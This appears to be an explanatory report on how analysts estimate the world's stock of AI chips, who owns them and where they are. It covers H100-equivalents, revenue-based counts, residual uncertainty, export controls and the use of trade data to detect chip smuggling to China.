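# Untracked AI Compute: How It Is Estimated and What the Uncertainty Means for Forecasts, Rules and Agreements

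## What does it mean for AI compute to be untracked?

AI compute is the capacity to train and run AI systems, and specialized chips supply nearly all of it. It is untracked when an observer cannot establish from the available records whether it exists, where it is, or who owns or uses it. Nobody keeps a complete register of these chips, so analysts estimate how many exist and who has them from company accounts, customs records, criminal cases, press reports and satellite images. These estimates have wide margins of error. The uncertainty matters to people who forecast AI progress and to governments that restrict chip sales or regulate the largest models. It would matter even more to countries that agreed to limit compute and had to verify each other's compliance.

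### AI chips and why people count them

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, does many simple calculations at once, as training and running an AI model requires. The American company Nvidia sells the most widely used ones, which are called GPUs because they descend from graphics processors. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei also have their own. Together these five companies had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes much of the public data on the subject. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of them. The main exception is Huawei, which now relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

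More compute lets a developer train a larger model, train it on more data, or run more experiments before choosing a design. It also lets the developer serve more users. Chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI found a breakdown, and the heads of most major AI companies have said they want more chips than they can get. A chip count is therefore a fair guide to what a company or country can attempt, though less so to what it will achieve, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

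A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is a total number of FLOP, while the speed of a chip is a number of FLOP per second (FLOP/s). People often confuse the two, but they differ as the distance a car has travelled differs from its speed.

The other pair is stock and flow. The compute stock is all the chips that exist, or that one party holds, on a given date. The flow is the new chips that arrive over a period. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You report that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which is a flow, is growing about 2.5 times a year. An export ban also acts on the flow, so even a perfect one would not remove the chips the buyer already has.

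### The H100-equivalent

A bare count of chips says little when one model is many times faster than another. Analysts therefore convert everything into multiples of one reference chip, Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of chip shipments, the formula is:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

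Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

"8-bit" means that the chip stores each number in eight binary digits. Halving the number of digits makes each number less precise but roughly doubles the chip's speed. The cloud-computing vendor Akash Network, citing Nvidia's datasheet, reports that the H100 does 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. "Dense" means that the speed is measured without sparsity, a shortcut that works only if a model's internal numbers follow a special pattern that ordinary models lack. Nvidia's specification sheets list the sparse speeds, which are twice the dense ones, so anyone who copies them without reading the footnote doubles the result.

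For most chips, the choice between 8-bit and 16-bit speed doesn't change the count in H100 equivalents (H100e), because both the chip and the H100 run twice as fast at 8 bits. The choice matters for chips with no 8-bit mode, for which Epoch AI substitutes the 16-bit speed. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but has no 8-bit mode counts as one H100e by 16-bit speed and as half of one under the 8-bit formula, so a fleet of 100,000 such chips counts as either 100,000 or 50,000 H100e. Older figures therefore need to be checked for which definition they use. Josh You and David Owen (2024), for example, defined the unit by 16-bit speed in *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips*.

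Rated speed also leaves out memory and networking. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 and so counts as one H100e, but it has 141 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with the H100's 80, and moves data in and out of that memory about 43% faster. This matters a lot for inference (running a finished model), where the processor is often idle until data arrives. Networking matters most in training, since thousands of chips must keep exchanging results. Ten thousand H100s in one building and the same number spread over fifty sites are equal in H100e, but the spread-out chips would be hard to use together to train a large model.

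In November 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, 2026) proposed an index that adds memory and chip-to-chip communication to FLOP/s. Using that index, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times. The difference makes it clearer how much leaving out memory and communication distorts estimates of capacity. The H100e remains the common unit mainly because calculating it requires only a chip count and a specification sheet.

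Later estimates of what a given stock could train need a conversion from chips to finished work. No chip runs at its rated speed for long, because it spends part of its time waiting for memory or for other chips. The share of rated speed that goes into useful calculation is the utilization, and 40% is a convenient assumption for a large training run. With 16-bit arithmetic and 86,400 seconds in a day, one H100 then does

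989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.40 × 86,400 s ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per day.

Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days would do about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.4 × 10¹⁹ per chip per day. The daily figure per chip falls to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ at 30% utilization and rises to 4.3 × 10¹⁹ at 50%. A developer who trains in 8-bit arithmetic could get up to twice as much compute from the same chips.

### What can be unknown about a chip

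A chip can become untracked at several points between the factory and its user, and each gap in tracking makes a different kind of estimate unreliable.

Epoch AI's count leaves out some chips entirely. It covers only the five largest designers, and its figures start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other three. For example, an AMD accelerator sold in 2023 is not in the total, though it may well still be running.

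Far more chips are counted in the total but have no identified owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a companion database, divides the stock among the large technology companies and a few other groups, and lists a significant minority under "Other". Much of that minority probably belongs to "neoclouds", young companies that rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest, and outsiders can't easily track the purchases of the dozens of smaller ones. The residual is what remains after subtracting the chips of all known owners. It measures how much of the stock analysts can't assign to an owner, which doesn't mean that those chips are in a hidden stockpile.

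AI compute can have a known owner but an unknown location. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by late 2025, according to press reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling. Nvidia checked the company's sites and cataloged equipment equivalent to some 86,000. There is no record of where the other 50,000 are. They may have gone to China, though Epoch AI considers it possible that none did. Much of the compute owned by ordinary companies also has no publicly known location, because American cloud providers often build abroad and public lists of large data centers cover only a minority of the world's AI compute.

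A chip's user may be a different company from its owner, and may be on another continent. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Epoch AI credits rented chips to their owner, so a ranking of owners greatly understates how much compute these two developers can use. Epoch AI's separate database, *AI Chip Users*, tries to correct for this among the largest developers. The same arrangement, known as remote access, lets a Chinese company train a model on chips in Malaysia. In such a case, the chips' owner and location may be public, but the cloud provider may be the only other company that knows who the customer is.

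The last two gaps concern whether a chip is running at all. Nvidia books a sale when the hardware reaches its direct customer, which can be a firm that assembles servers. The servers must then be assembled, shipped and installed, and chips can also sit in a warehouse because a site has no electricity for them. The faster the stock grows, the larger the share of chips this delay keeps out of use. If the stock grows 2.5 times a year and chips take three months to come online, about a fifth of all chips sold so far are not yet running.

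Epoch AI's totals also overstate working compute because they include dead and discarded chips, but this probably matters less. At the same rate of growth, chips more than four years old make up less than 3% of everything delivered, so subtracting all of them would barely change the total. Early failures among newer chips would reduce it more.

Estimates of the world total already include smuggled Nvidia chips, because those estimates start from Nvidia's revenue. When a smuggler buys Nvidia servers through a front company and ships them to China, Nvidia has already booked the sale. Adding an estimate of smuggled chips to the world total therefore counts the same hardware twice. The smuggler has falsified the chips' owner and location, so the right correction moves them from "Other", or from a named buyer, to China. This applies only to designers whose sales the estimate covers. A chip that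 a Chinese factory made and sold without leaving any public trace would have to be added to the total.

### Why some buyers hide

Trade restrictions cause much of the concealment. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of all AI chips above a certain performance. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes how the department closed loopholes in that rule in October 2023. Nvidia sold China a weaker chip within the limits, the H20, until April 2025, when the department required a license for that too. The department relented in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, made it possible to export the much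 stronger H200. The bureau, which is the Commerce Department's export-control agency, now reviews applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming denial, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The newest rule limits remote access. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license for advanced chips that they know will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

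These reversals make the evidence harder to interpret. In 2025, an H200 in a Chinese data center was strong evidence of smuggling. In late 2026 it may be there under license, so an investigator needs to know when it arrived. The November rule also gives data center operators outside China a new reason to be discreet, because they could previously rent to Chinese customers fairly openly and must now account for who those customers are.

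### How to read the estimates

Estimates of untracked compute usually consist of a median and a 90% interval. The estimator thinks the true value is equally likely to be above or below the median and has a 90% chance of being within the interval, with a 5% chance of being below it and a 5% chance of being above it. Most intervals in Epoch AI's sales data run from about two-thirds of the median to 1.5 times the median, so a median of one million chips would have an interval of roughly 700,000 to 1.5 million.

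Uncertainty intervals for hidden quantities tend to extend further above the central estimate than below it. Suppose investigators know of 100 smuggled chips and want to estimate the total. They need the detection rate, which is the share of all smuggled chips that appears in known cases. Their best guess is 25%, but it could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The total would be 125 chips at 80%, 400 at 25%, and 1,000 at 10%, so the high end is 600 above the central estimate and the low end is 275 below it. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is right-skewed in the same way, with a median of 660,000 H100e and an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so a reader who remembers only the median will miss how far above it the true figure could be.

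Real estimates combine several uncertain inputs, such as the number of cases, the chips in each case and the detection rate. Analysts handle this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval is what remains after cutting off the lowest and highest 5%. Multiplying all the low guesses together and then all the high ones would give too wide a range, because independent inputs seldom reach their extremes at once. But if the range for the detection rate was a guess, the simulated interval still depends on that guess, however many times the calculation is repeated.

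Estimates of different companies' Nvidia holdings can share errors because they depend on the same estimate of how many chips Nvidia sold in total. If that total is too high, both companies' holdings are overestimated. Epoch AI warns that even when the intervals for two companies overlap, the one with the larger median may still have the larger holdings once the total is fixed.

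## How well do company accounts reveal the world's stock of AI chips?

Most AI chips come from a few companies that must publish their revenue, so accounts are the best public evidence of how many chips exist. They are weaker evidence of who holds the chips, and provide very little information about where the chips are or whether they are running.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia has supplied nearly two-thirds of the world's AI compute, so its accounts matter most. Epoch AI starts from the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for "Compute", which covers AI chips and the servers around them but leaves out networking equipment. A little of this revenue comes from software and cloud services, so Epoch AI counts 95% to 99% of it as hardware. It then splits the hardware revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say when they present their results,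 and divides by price:

chips sold = revenue from a model ÷ average price of that model

The quarter from February to April 2025 makes a good example because Nvidia was selling three very different products. These were the H20, its weakened chip for China; the H100 and H200, which belong to a generation called Hopper; and the B200, from the newer Blackwell generation. H20 sales were $4.6 billion, or about 13% of Compute revenue, which puts the total at roughly $35 billion and the hardware part at $34 billion. Nvidia said Blackwell made up nearly 70%, which leaves about $5.6 billion for Hopper. The midpoints of Epoch AI's price ranges then give these results:

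| Chip | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $23.8 billion | $37,200 | 640,000 | 2.53 | 1,620,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.6 billion | $25,600 | 220,000 | 1 | 220,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 400,000 | 0.15 | 60,000 |
| Total | $34 billion | | 1,260,000 | | 1,900,000 |

The H20s are almost a third of the chips but only 3% of the computing power. The price of the B200 affects the total far more than the H20s do. Epoch AI puts that price between $33,000 and $42,000, and moving from the bottom of the range to the top lowers the quarter's total from 2.1 million H100e to 1.7 million. The full model runs all the uncertain inputs through a Monte Carlo simulation.

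Prices are uncertain because Nvidia publishes no price list and large customers negotiate. Press and analyst reports of the H100's price range from about $20,000 to $40,000. Some of the spread arises because Nvidia sells some chips on their own and others inside complete servers, whose other parts raise its revenue per chip.

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. (His slide gave 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each one separately.) These figures provide a check on Epoch AI's model, which gives 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% too many, and 2.54 million Blackwells, 15% too few. The errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, but the model underestimates total computing power by about 7% because a Blackwell counts for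 about 2.5 Hoppers.

This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI took Huang's figures into account when it set its prices. According to its changelog, Epoch AI fixed a bug in January 2026 that had made Nvidia's prices too high in the model. The fix pushed the Hopper count above Huang's number, so the analysts raised their price assumptions, which brought the count almost back to where it had started. The Blackwell gap is therefore a better guide to the method's accuracy. Huang also said the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, while Epoch AI's reading of the accounts gives about $126 billion. This difference is unexplained, though rounding may account for some of it, as may sales of servers and of a cheaper chip that the model leaves out.

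### The other designers

Google has kept nearly all its TPUs for itself, so there are few sales to count. But it buys them from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and publishes its own accounts. Broadcom had $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, of which about $13 billion came from custom processors, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of that to Google. For the price, it estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin:

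price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

A TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a 60% margin, close to Epoch AI's median of $12,000. The least certain input is the mix of TPU versions made in each quarter, for which Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts. When it revised the mix and the margins in January 2026, the estimated number of TPUs rose by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%.

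Amazon doesn't publish revenue for its Trainium chips, so Epoch AI first estimated how many Trainium2 chips two large Amazon data centers held, then scaled up using the share of Amazon's fleet that these sites probably represented. This gave 2.5 million chips by the end of 2025, and in a note in the January 2026 version of its data, Epoch AI said its analysts were "relatively confident" that the number was above 2 million. In February, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. The correction lowered the world total by only about 0.7 million H100e, because Trainium2 is a small part of it. Still, the first estimate, made without revenue figures, was 1.8 times Amazon's figure, a much larger error than any in the Nvidia count.

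AMD reports a single revenue figure for AI chips and ordinary server processors. But it disclosed that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI uses that as the starting point for its estimates. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that AI chips made up between 25% and 50% of the combined figure, depending on the quarter.

Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates of how many Ascend AI chips Huawei made. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 and the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI's own estimate is about 800,000, or 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. The Commerce Department's figure is far below that interval, and Epoch AI describes its ranges for Huawei's chip numbers as "relatively unprincipled".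 Its database now also includes Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer whose annual report gives unit sales. Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, or about 29,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's database leaves out several chip designers. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, though most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's power. The database also omits AI chips from Microsoft, Intel and startups such as Cerebras, as well as gaming GPUs, which can run small models. Epoch believes that all these missing chips make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute, but admits that this rests partly on limited research and on the assumption that people would have heard of a larger rival. Sales from before the database's starting years are missing too, but they matter little because the stock has grown so fast since then.

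### A ceiling from component supply

Chipmakers can't build more chips than their suppliers provide parts for, so the supply of parts offers a check on estimates of chip production that doesn't depend on guessing Nvidia's prices. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains, two inputs have been especially scarce. One is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply in quantity. The other is advanced packaging, the step in which TSMC joins the memory to the processor. Packaging was the tighter limit in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory became tighter later in 2025.

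Epoch AI estimates the total supply of the kinds of packaging and memory that AI chips use. For packaging, it uses industry reports of TSMC's capacity, which rose from about 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to between 65,000 and 75,000 at the end of 2025. For memory, it uses the manufacturers' revenue, which was about $35 billion in 2025. It then calculates that the chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD would have needed about 87% of the packaging and 90% of the memory in 2025.

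A result above 100% would have meant that the chip counts were too high or the supply estimates too low. The actual result also limits how far the counts can be too low. Nvidia used about 69% of the memory, so the unused 10% would have let it make at most 14% more chips of the same kind (10 ÷ 69), and only if nobody else had bought any of that memory. A designer that Epoch AI had missed could have used at most a ninth as much memory as the four companies together, which supports Epoch AI's view that the missing designers are small. But the total memory supply is itself an estimate, and the unused memory could have gone into more chips if each needed less. The packaging figure covers only TSMC, so it doesn't limit the number of chips that Huawei makes through its separate supply chain.

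The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that no tracked company used can also hint at future Chinese chips before they are made. In the last quarter of 2024, this leftover was 36% of the world's supply, worth about $2.65 billion. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung had shipped about 7 million stacks of memory to Chinese companies that December, just before new US export controls took effect. Epoch AI values those stacks at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, which would explain more than half of the leftover. In the next quarter, the leftover fell to 15% of supply.

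### The world total and its growth

By the end of 2025, the designers in the database had sold about 20 million H100e, more than half of them in that year. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of sales by designer, shows about 4.5 million H100e sold in the last quarter of 2025, including just under 3 million by Nvidia and almost 1 million by Google. Sales have grown a lot since. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second.

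If quarterly sales kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, as they have on average since 2024, the total would have reached roughly 42 million H100e by the end of September 2026. Applying Li's estimate that 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold in a year to the total for September 2025 gives a similar figure of 41 million.

An older growth figure of 3.3 times a year, still in circulation, also describes the flow of new chips. Epoch AI presented it as growth in the total available computing capacity since 2022, which sounds like growth in the stock, but fitted the trend to the compute sold each quarter, according to the method Emberson quotes in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. The older and newer figures differ mainly in the years they cover. The older one includes 2023, when Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT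 and GPT-4. Its 90% interval was 2.7 to 4.1, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), so the newer rate is below the whole range.

If sales grew at a constant rate for long enough, the stock would grow at that rate too. After a slowdown, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while, because the earlier boom left few old chips relative to new ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives figures for 2025 that fit this pattern, with the stock tripling while newly installed compute was 2.7 times that of 2024. Choosing the wrong rate soon leads to large forecast errors, since two years of growth at 3.3 times a year multiply sales by about 11, while two years at 2.5 multiply them by about 6.

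Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Part of any slowdown may be a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its newest chip, Rubin, by the end of its July quarter.

### Assigning the chips to owners

The largest owners of AI chips are Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, which the industry calls hyperscalers. Nvidia doesn't publish what each of them buys, but it has repeatedly said that the big cloud companies bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide this half among them. For 2024, the estimated shares of Nvidia's data center revenue were 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta, and 8% each for Amazon and Google.

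Epoch AI then compares the results with the companies' reported capital spending on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia's products would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI boom. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised the share to about 13%. It also adds 3% to 6% to the hyperscalers' chip counts, because these companies probably get discounts of 5% to 10% and so receive more chips for the same money.

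The evidence is better for two other companies. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2024. Epoch AI used these figures to work out how much power each GPU needs, including its share of the server. It then used CoreWeave's later power figures to estimate the fleet at about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025. As a check, the chips in operation should have earned about $4.9 billion that year at typical rental prices, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, Epoch AI counts the capacity of its two main data centers near Memphis, which was about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

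Epoch AI assigns all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. This assumption is becoming less reliable for TPUs, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth directly from Broadcom, and deliveries appear to have started in early 2026.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a July paper on enforcing AI agreements, reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of a stock of 20.2 million "chips" to named companies. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners.

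The unit must be H100e, however, because the Chinese figure fits estimates in H100e better than counts of physical chips. Epoch AI estimates official Nvidia sales to China since 2022 at 400,000 H100e and Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 at 710,000, a total of 1.11 million. In physical chips, Huawei's output alone would be about 1.25 million. The New York Times, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, also gives roughly 1.16 million "H100-equivalent chips" for Chinese companies at the end of 2025. The world total fits either unit, since about 20 million physical chips had also been sold by late 2025. The figure for named companies is consistent with H100e too. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers held around 71% of the world's AI compute, or 14.3 million H100e, and adding xAI and CoreWeave brings this to 15.7 million.

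The public record allows for Koopmanschap and Barten's claim that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, which leaves room for hidden facilities. But much of the 3.36 million probably belongs to the smaller neoclouds. Many of them take part in projects supported by governments outside the United States. Nvidia calls these projects "sovereign AI", and they brought in 15% of its data center revenue in 2025. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100e. Some of the rest was smuggled into China, since the 1.12 million for China includes only official sales.

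### Why the residual is so uncertain

The 4.5 million is a residual, the difference between two much larger estimates. Subtracting one from the other makes the number smaller without making the errors smaller. If T is the total, K is the amount traced to named companies, and each σ is a standard error (the typical size of a mistake), then the residual R = T − K has the standard error

σ_R = √(σ_T² + σ_K² − 2ρσ_Tσ_K)

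where ρ is the correlation between the two errors, from −1 to 1. Suppose that each estimate is typically off by 10%, which is 2.02 million H100e for the total and 1.57 million for the traced part. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and

σ_R = √(2.02² + 1.57²) ≈ 2.6 million.

A 10% error in each input produces a 57% error in the residual. The 90% interval would run from about 0.3 million to 8.7 million, so the residual could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate.

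Errors that move together partly cancel. The standard error falls to 1.8 million if the correlation is 0.5, to 0.9 million if it is 0.9, and to 0.45 million, or 10% of the residual, if it is perfect. Errors that move in opposite directions increase the standard error, which reaches 3.1 million at a correlation of −0.5.

Epoch AI calculates most companies' holdings from the same sales estimates that make up its world total, so errors in the two should be highly correlated. If it has counted 200,000 TPUs too many, the world total and Google's holdings are both 200,000 too high, and the residual (the total minus known holdings) doesn't change. For Nvidia chips, it multiplies total sales by each hyperscaler's share, so a total that is 10% too high makes the residual about 10% too high.

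The shares are then the larger source of error. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so an error of five percentage points in the hyperscalers' combined share would move about 650,000 H100e into or out of the residual. If the shares are typically off by five points and Nvidia's total by 10%, the estimate of 3.36 million H100e for "other owners" has a standard error of about 0.7 million. That is more than xAI owned at the time, but far less than the formula for independent errors would give.

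### What the accounts leave out

Even a perfect count of a company's chips wouldn't show how the company uses them. Epoch AI found that Google owned more AI compute than anyone else at the end of 2025, thanks to its TPUs. Google divides its chips among its AI lab Google DeepMind, its search and advertising systems, and cloud customers such as Anthropic, but it doesn't publish the split. Meta also uses AI chips both to develop models and to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

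For OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates chip numbers mostly from electricity use. OpenAI disclosed using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Given the chips Nvidia was selling, that corresponds to 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud bills gives 1.64 million. The power figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts, deserves more caution because it comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. It implies 1.1 million to 1.3 million H100e. Together the two would have been using about 15% of the chips sold by then.

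A chip that Nvidia has sold may also be waiting for a server, a building or electricity. Epoch AI assumes that the wait lasts between about six weeks and six months. If it lasts three months, all 4.5 million H100e sold in the last three months of 2025 were still idle at the end of the year, which is as much compute as the residual. The delay varies between owners. By late 2025 CoreWeave was probably timing chips to arrive about five weeks before the power, and only about 8% of its compute was waiting.

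The sales total leaves out chips that have been made but not sold. Nvidia held about 700,000 finished H200s at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. It was probably keeping them to sell in China once the US government allowed it. They would add about 3.5% to the total sold by then.

Epoch AI's sales data also show that retired chips matter little. The oldest Nvidia chips in the data are the A100, the flagship before the H100, and the A800, the A100's version for China. All the A100s and A800s sold since the start of 2022 add up to about 320,000 H100e, or 1.6% of the world total at the end of 2025.

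The accounts are least helpful on where the chips are. About a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in its last financial year came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan, but many of these only assemble servers. Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data center revenue from these customers was for buyers in the United States and Europe. To locate chips, Epoch AI has instead used customs records, which suggest that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. It has also used a map of large sites, which covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

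## What can trade records show about diverted chips?

Most AI chips cross at least one border between a Taiwanese factory and a data center, and customs offices on both sides record the goods and their value. These records cover movements that company accounts leave out, such as a resale from Malaysia to China. But they seldom identify the chip model, and ordinary differences in bookkeeping can produce the same pattern as smuggling.

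### The gap between Malaysia's exports and China's imports

A shipment between two countries should appear twice in the world's trade figures, once as the sender's export and once as the receiver's import. Mirror statistics compare the two:

gap = imports recorded by the receiver − exports recorded by the sender

If both countries count the same goods in the same way, one's recorded exports roughly match the other's recorded imports. Juniewicz compared these records for servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Epoch AI, September 2026). China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The "$3B" in the title is the $3.2 billion difference, rounded.

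Smuggled servers can appear in Chinese import records because most of these sales broke American law, so smugglers mainly had to deceive people on the export side. The Chinese importer had little reason to lie to Chinese customs, and needed genuine papers for tax and accounting. Diversion should therefore reduce recorded exports more than recorded imports, as in the Malaysian figures. This may be less true from now on, because China has since restricted some Nvidia imports itself, and a server that smugglers misdescribe to both customs offices leaves no gap between export and import records.

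"Consistent with" means that $3 billion of smuggling would produce about this gap, but other causes could too. The gap also isn't an upper limit on smuggling through Malaysia. It may not include chips that went on to China through another country, and some of the $0.6 billion that Malaysia recorded could be restricted servers that exporters declared openly.

### Other ways to get a gap

Freight and insurance can explain only a small part of the gap. Countries usually include these costs in the value of imports but not exports, so the importing country records a slightly higher value for the same goods. If freight and insurance added 10%, a generous allowance for such expensive goods, China would record Malaysia's $0.6 billion of exports as $0.66 billion of imports. That would explain about 2% of the gap.

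Transit time has little effect on annual trade figures for goods sent by air, since only shipments in the last days of December are recorded as exports in one year and imports in the next. Storage on the way can have a much larger effect. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. At $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, almost four times China's recorded server imports from Malaysia over two years. If a supplier's country records such a stockpile as an export to China in one year and China records the import in the next, comparisons of the two countries' figures will be badly off for both years.

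Customs codes are a harder problem because none of the six-digit product codes that countries share is reserved for AI hardware. According to the technology site Tom's Hardware, Nvidia files complete systems under 8471.50 and separate accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30, the code for computer parts. Some analysts also watch 8471.80, a catch-all for other computer units. An AI server worth $400,000 shares a code with ordinary servers worth a few thousand dollars. Tom's Hardware also says the codes can't separate AI servers from cheap laptops, but this is a slight exaggeration, because laptops have their own six-digit code.

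A false gap appears when two customs offices classify the same machine differently. If Malaysia calls a shipment computer parts and China calls it servers, China's recorded server imports from Malaysia will exceed Malaysia's recorded server exports to China, and the reverse will be true for parts. An analyst can remove this error by adding up trade under all the likely codes before comparing the two countries' figures, but the totals will then include more ordinary computers.

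Trade codes for chips are no better than codes for servers at identifying AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses the code for processors as a stand-in for AI chips and puts world imports under that code at $304 billion in 2023. The prices and quantities in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* imply that Nvidia sold about $29 billion of AI chips that year, less than a tenth as much. Many of those chips would have crossed borders on boards or inside servers, under other codes.

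Customs offices classify a finished product and ignore the parts inside it, according to *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (Miller, 2025), a report for the American Enterprise Institute think tank. Miller estimates that the United States used about $156 billion of chips in 2024. It made roughly $68 billion worth and reported only $40 billion of chip imports, so around $50 billion must have arrived inside phones, cars, computers and other goods. Miller also found that Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines and Vietnam are among the largest exporters of chips to the United States, although they manufacture few or none. Their factories package chips made in other countries, including some from the United States. The country named in a trade record may therefore have handled only the last step of production.

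The most serious innocent explanation is that importers and exporters can record different countries for the same goods. Under international guidelines, which China's statistics follow, importers report where goods were made, while exporters report where they think the goods are going. Suppose a Malaysian factory sells $100 million of servers to a distributor in Singapore, which sells them to a Chinese company. China records $100 million of imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia records $100 million of exports to Singapore. China's recorded imports from Malaysia then exceed Malaysia's recorded exports to China by $100 million, even though nobody lied.

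Malaysia exports so much electronics that even a small share with a different recorded destination could fill the whole two-year gap in servers, if enough of those goods were servers. Its electrical and electronic exports rose 39.7% to 383 billion ringgit in the first five months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia's trade surplus hits record high in first 5 months* (2026). That implies about $66 billion in the same months of 2025, and the gap is about 5% of that amount.

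The same rule also weakens the smuggling explanation. A server made in Taiwan and only reloaded in Malaysia should appear in China's statistics as Taiwanese, so it shouldn't be part of the $3.8 billion. If the gap consists of diverted servers, importers must have declared Malaysia as the origin, either because the smugglers' papers listed it or because someone assembled the servers there.

Hong Kong and Singapore add more mismatches because much of their trade is re-exporting other countries' goods. UN data treat Hong Kong as separate from mainland China, so a chip that goes from Taiwan to Shenzhen through Hong Kong can count as an export twice. Miller cites this as one reason recorded chip exports reached about $800 billion in 2023, more than the $627 billion of chips the whole industry sold in 2024. Smugglers use such routes too. Pacific Forum recounts that police in Singapore arrested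 three men in February 2025 over illegal sales of servers with Nvidia chips, which then went to Malaysia.

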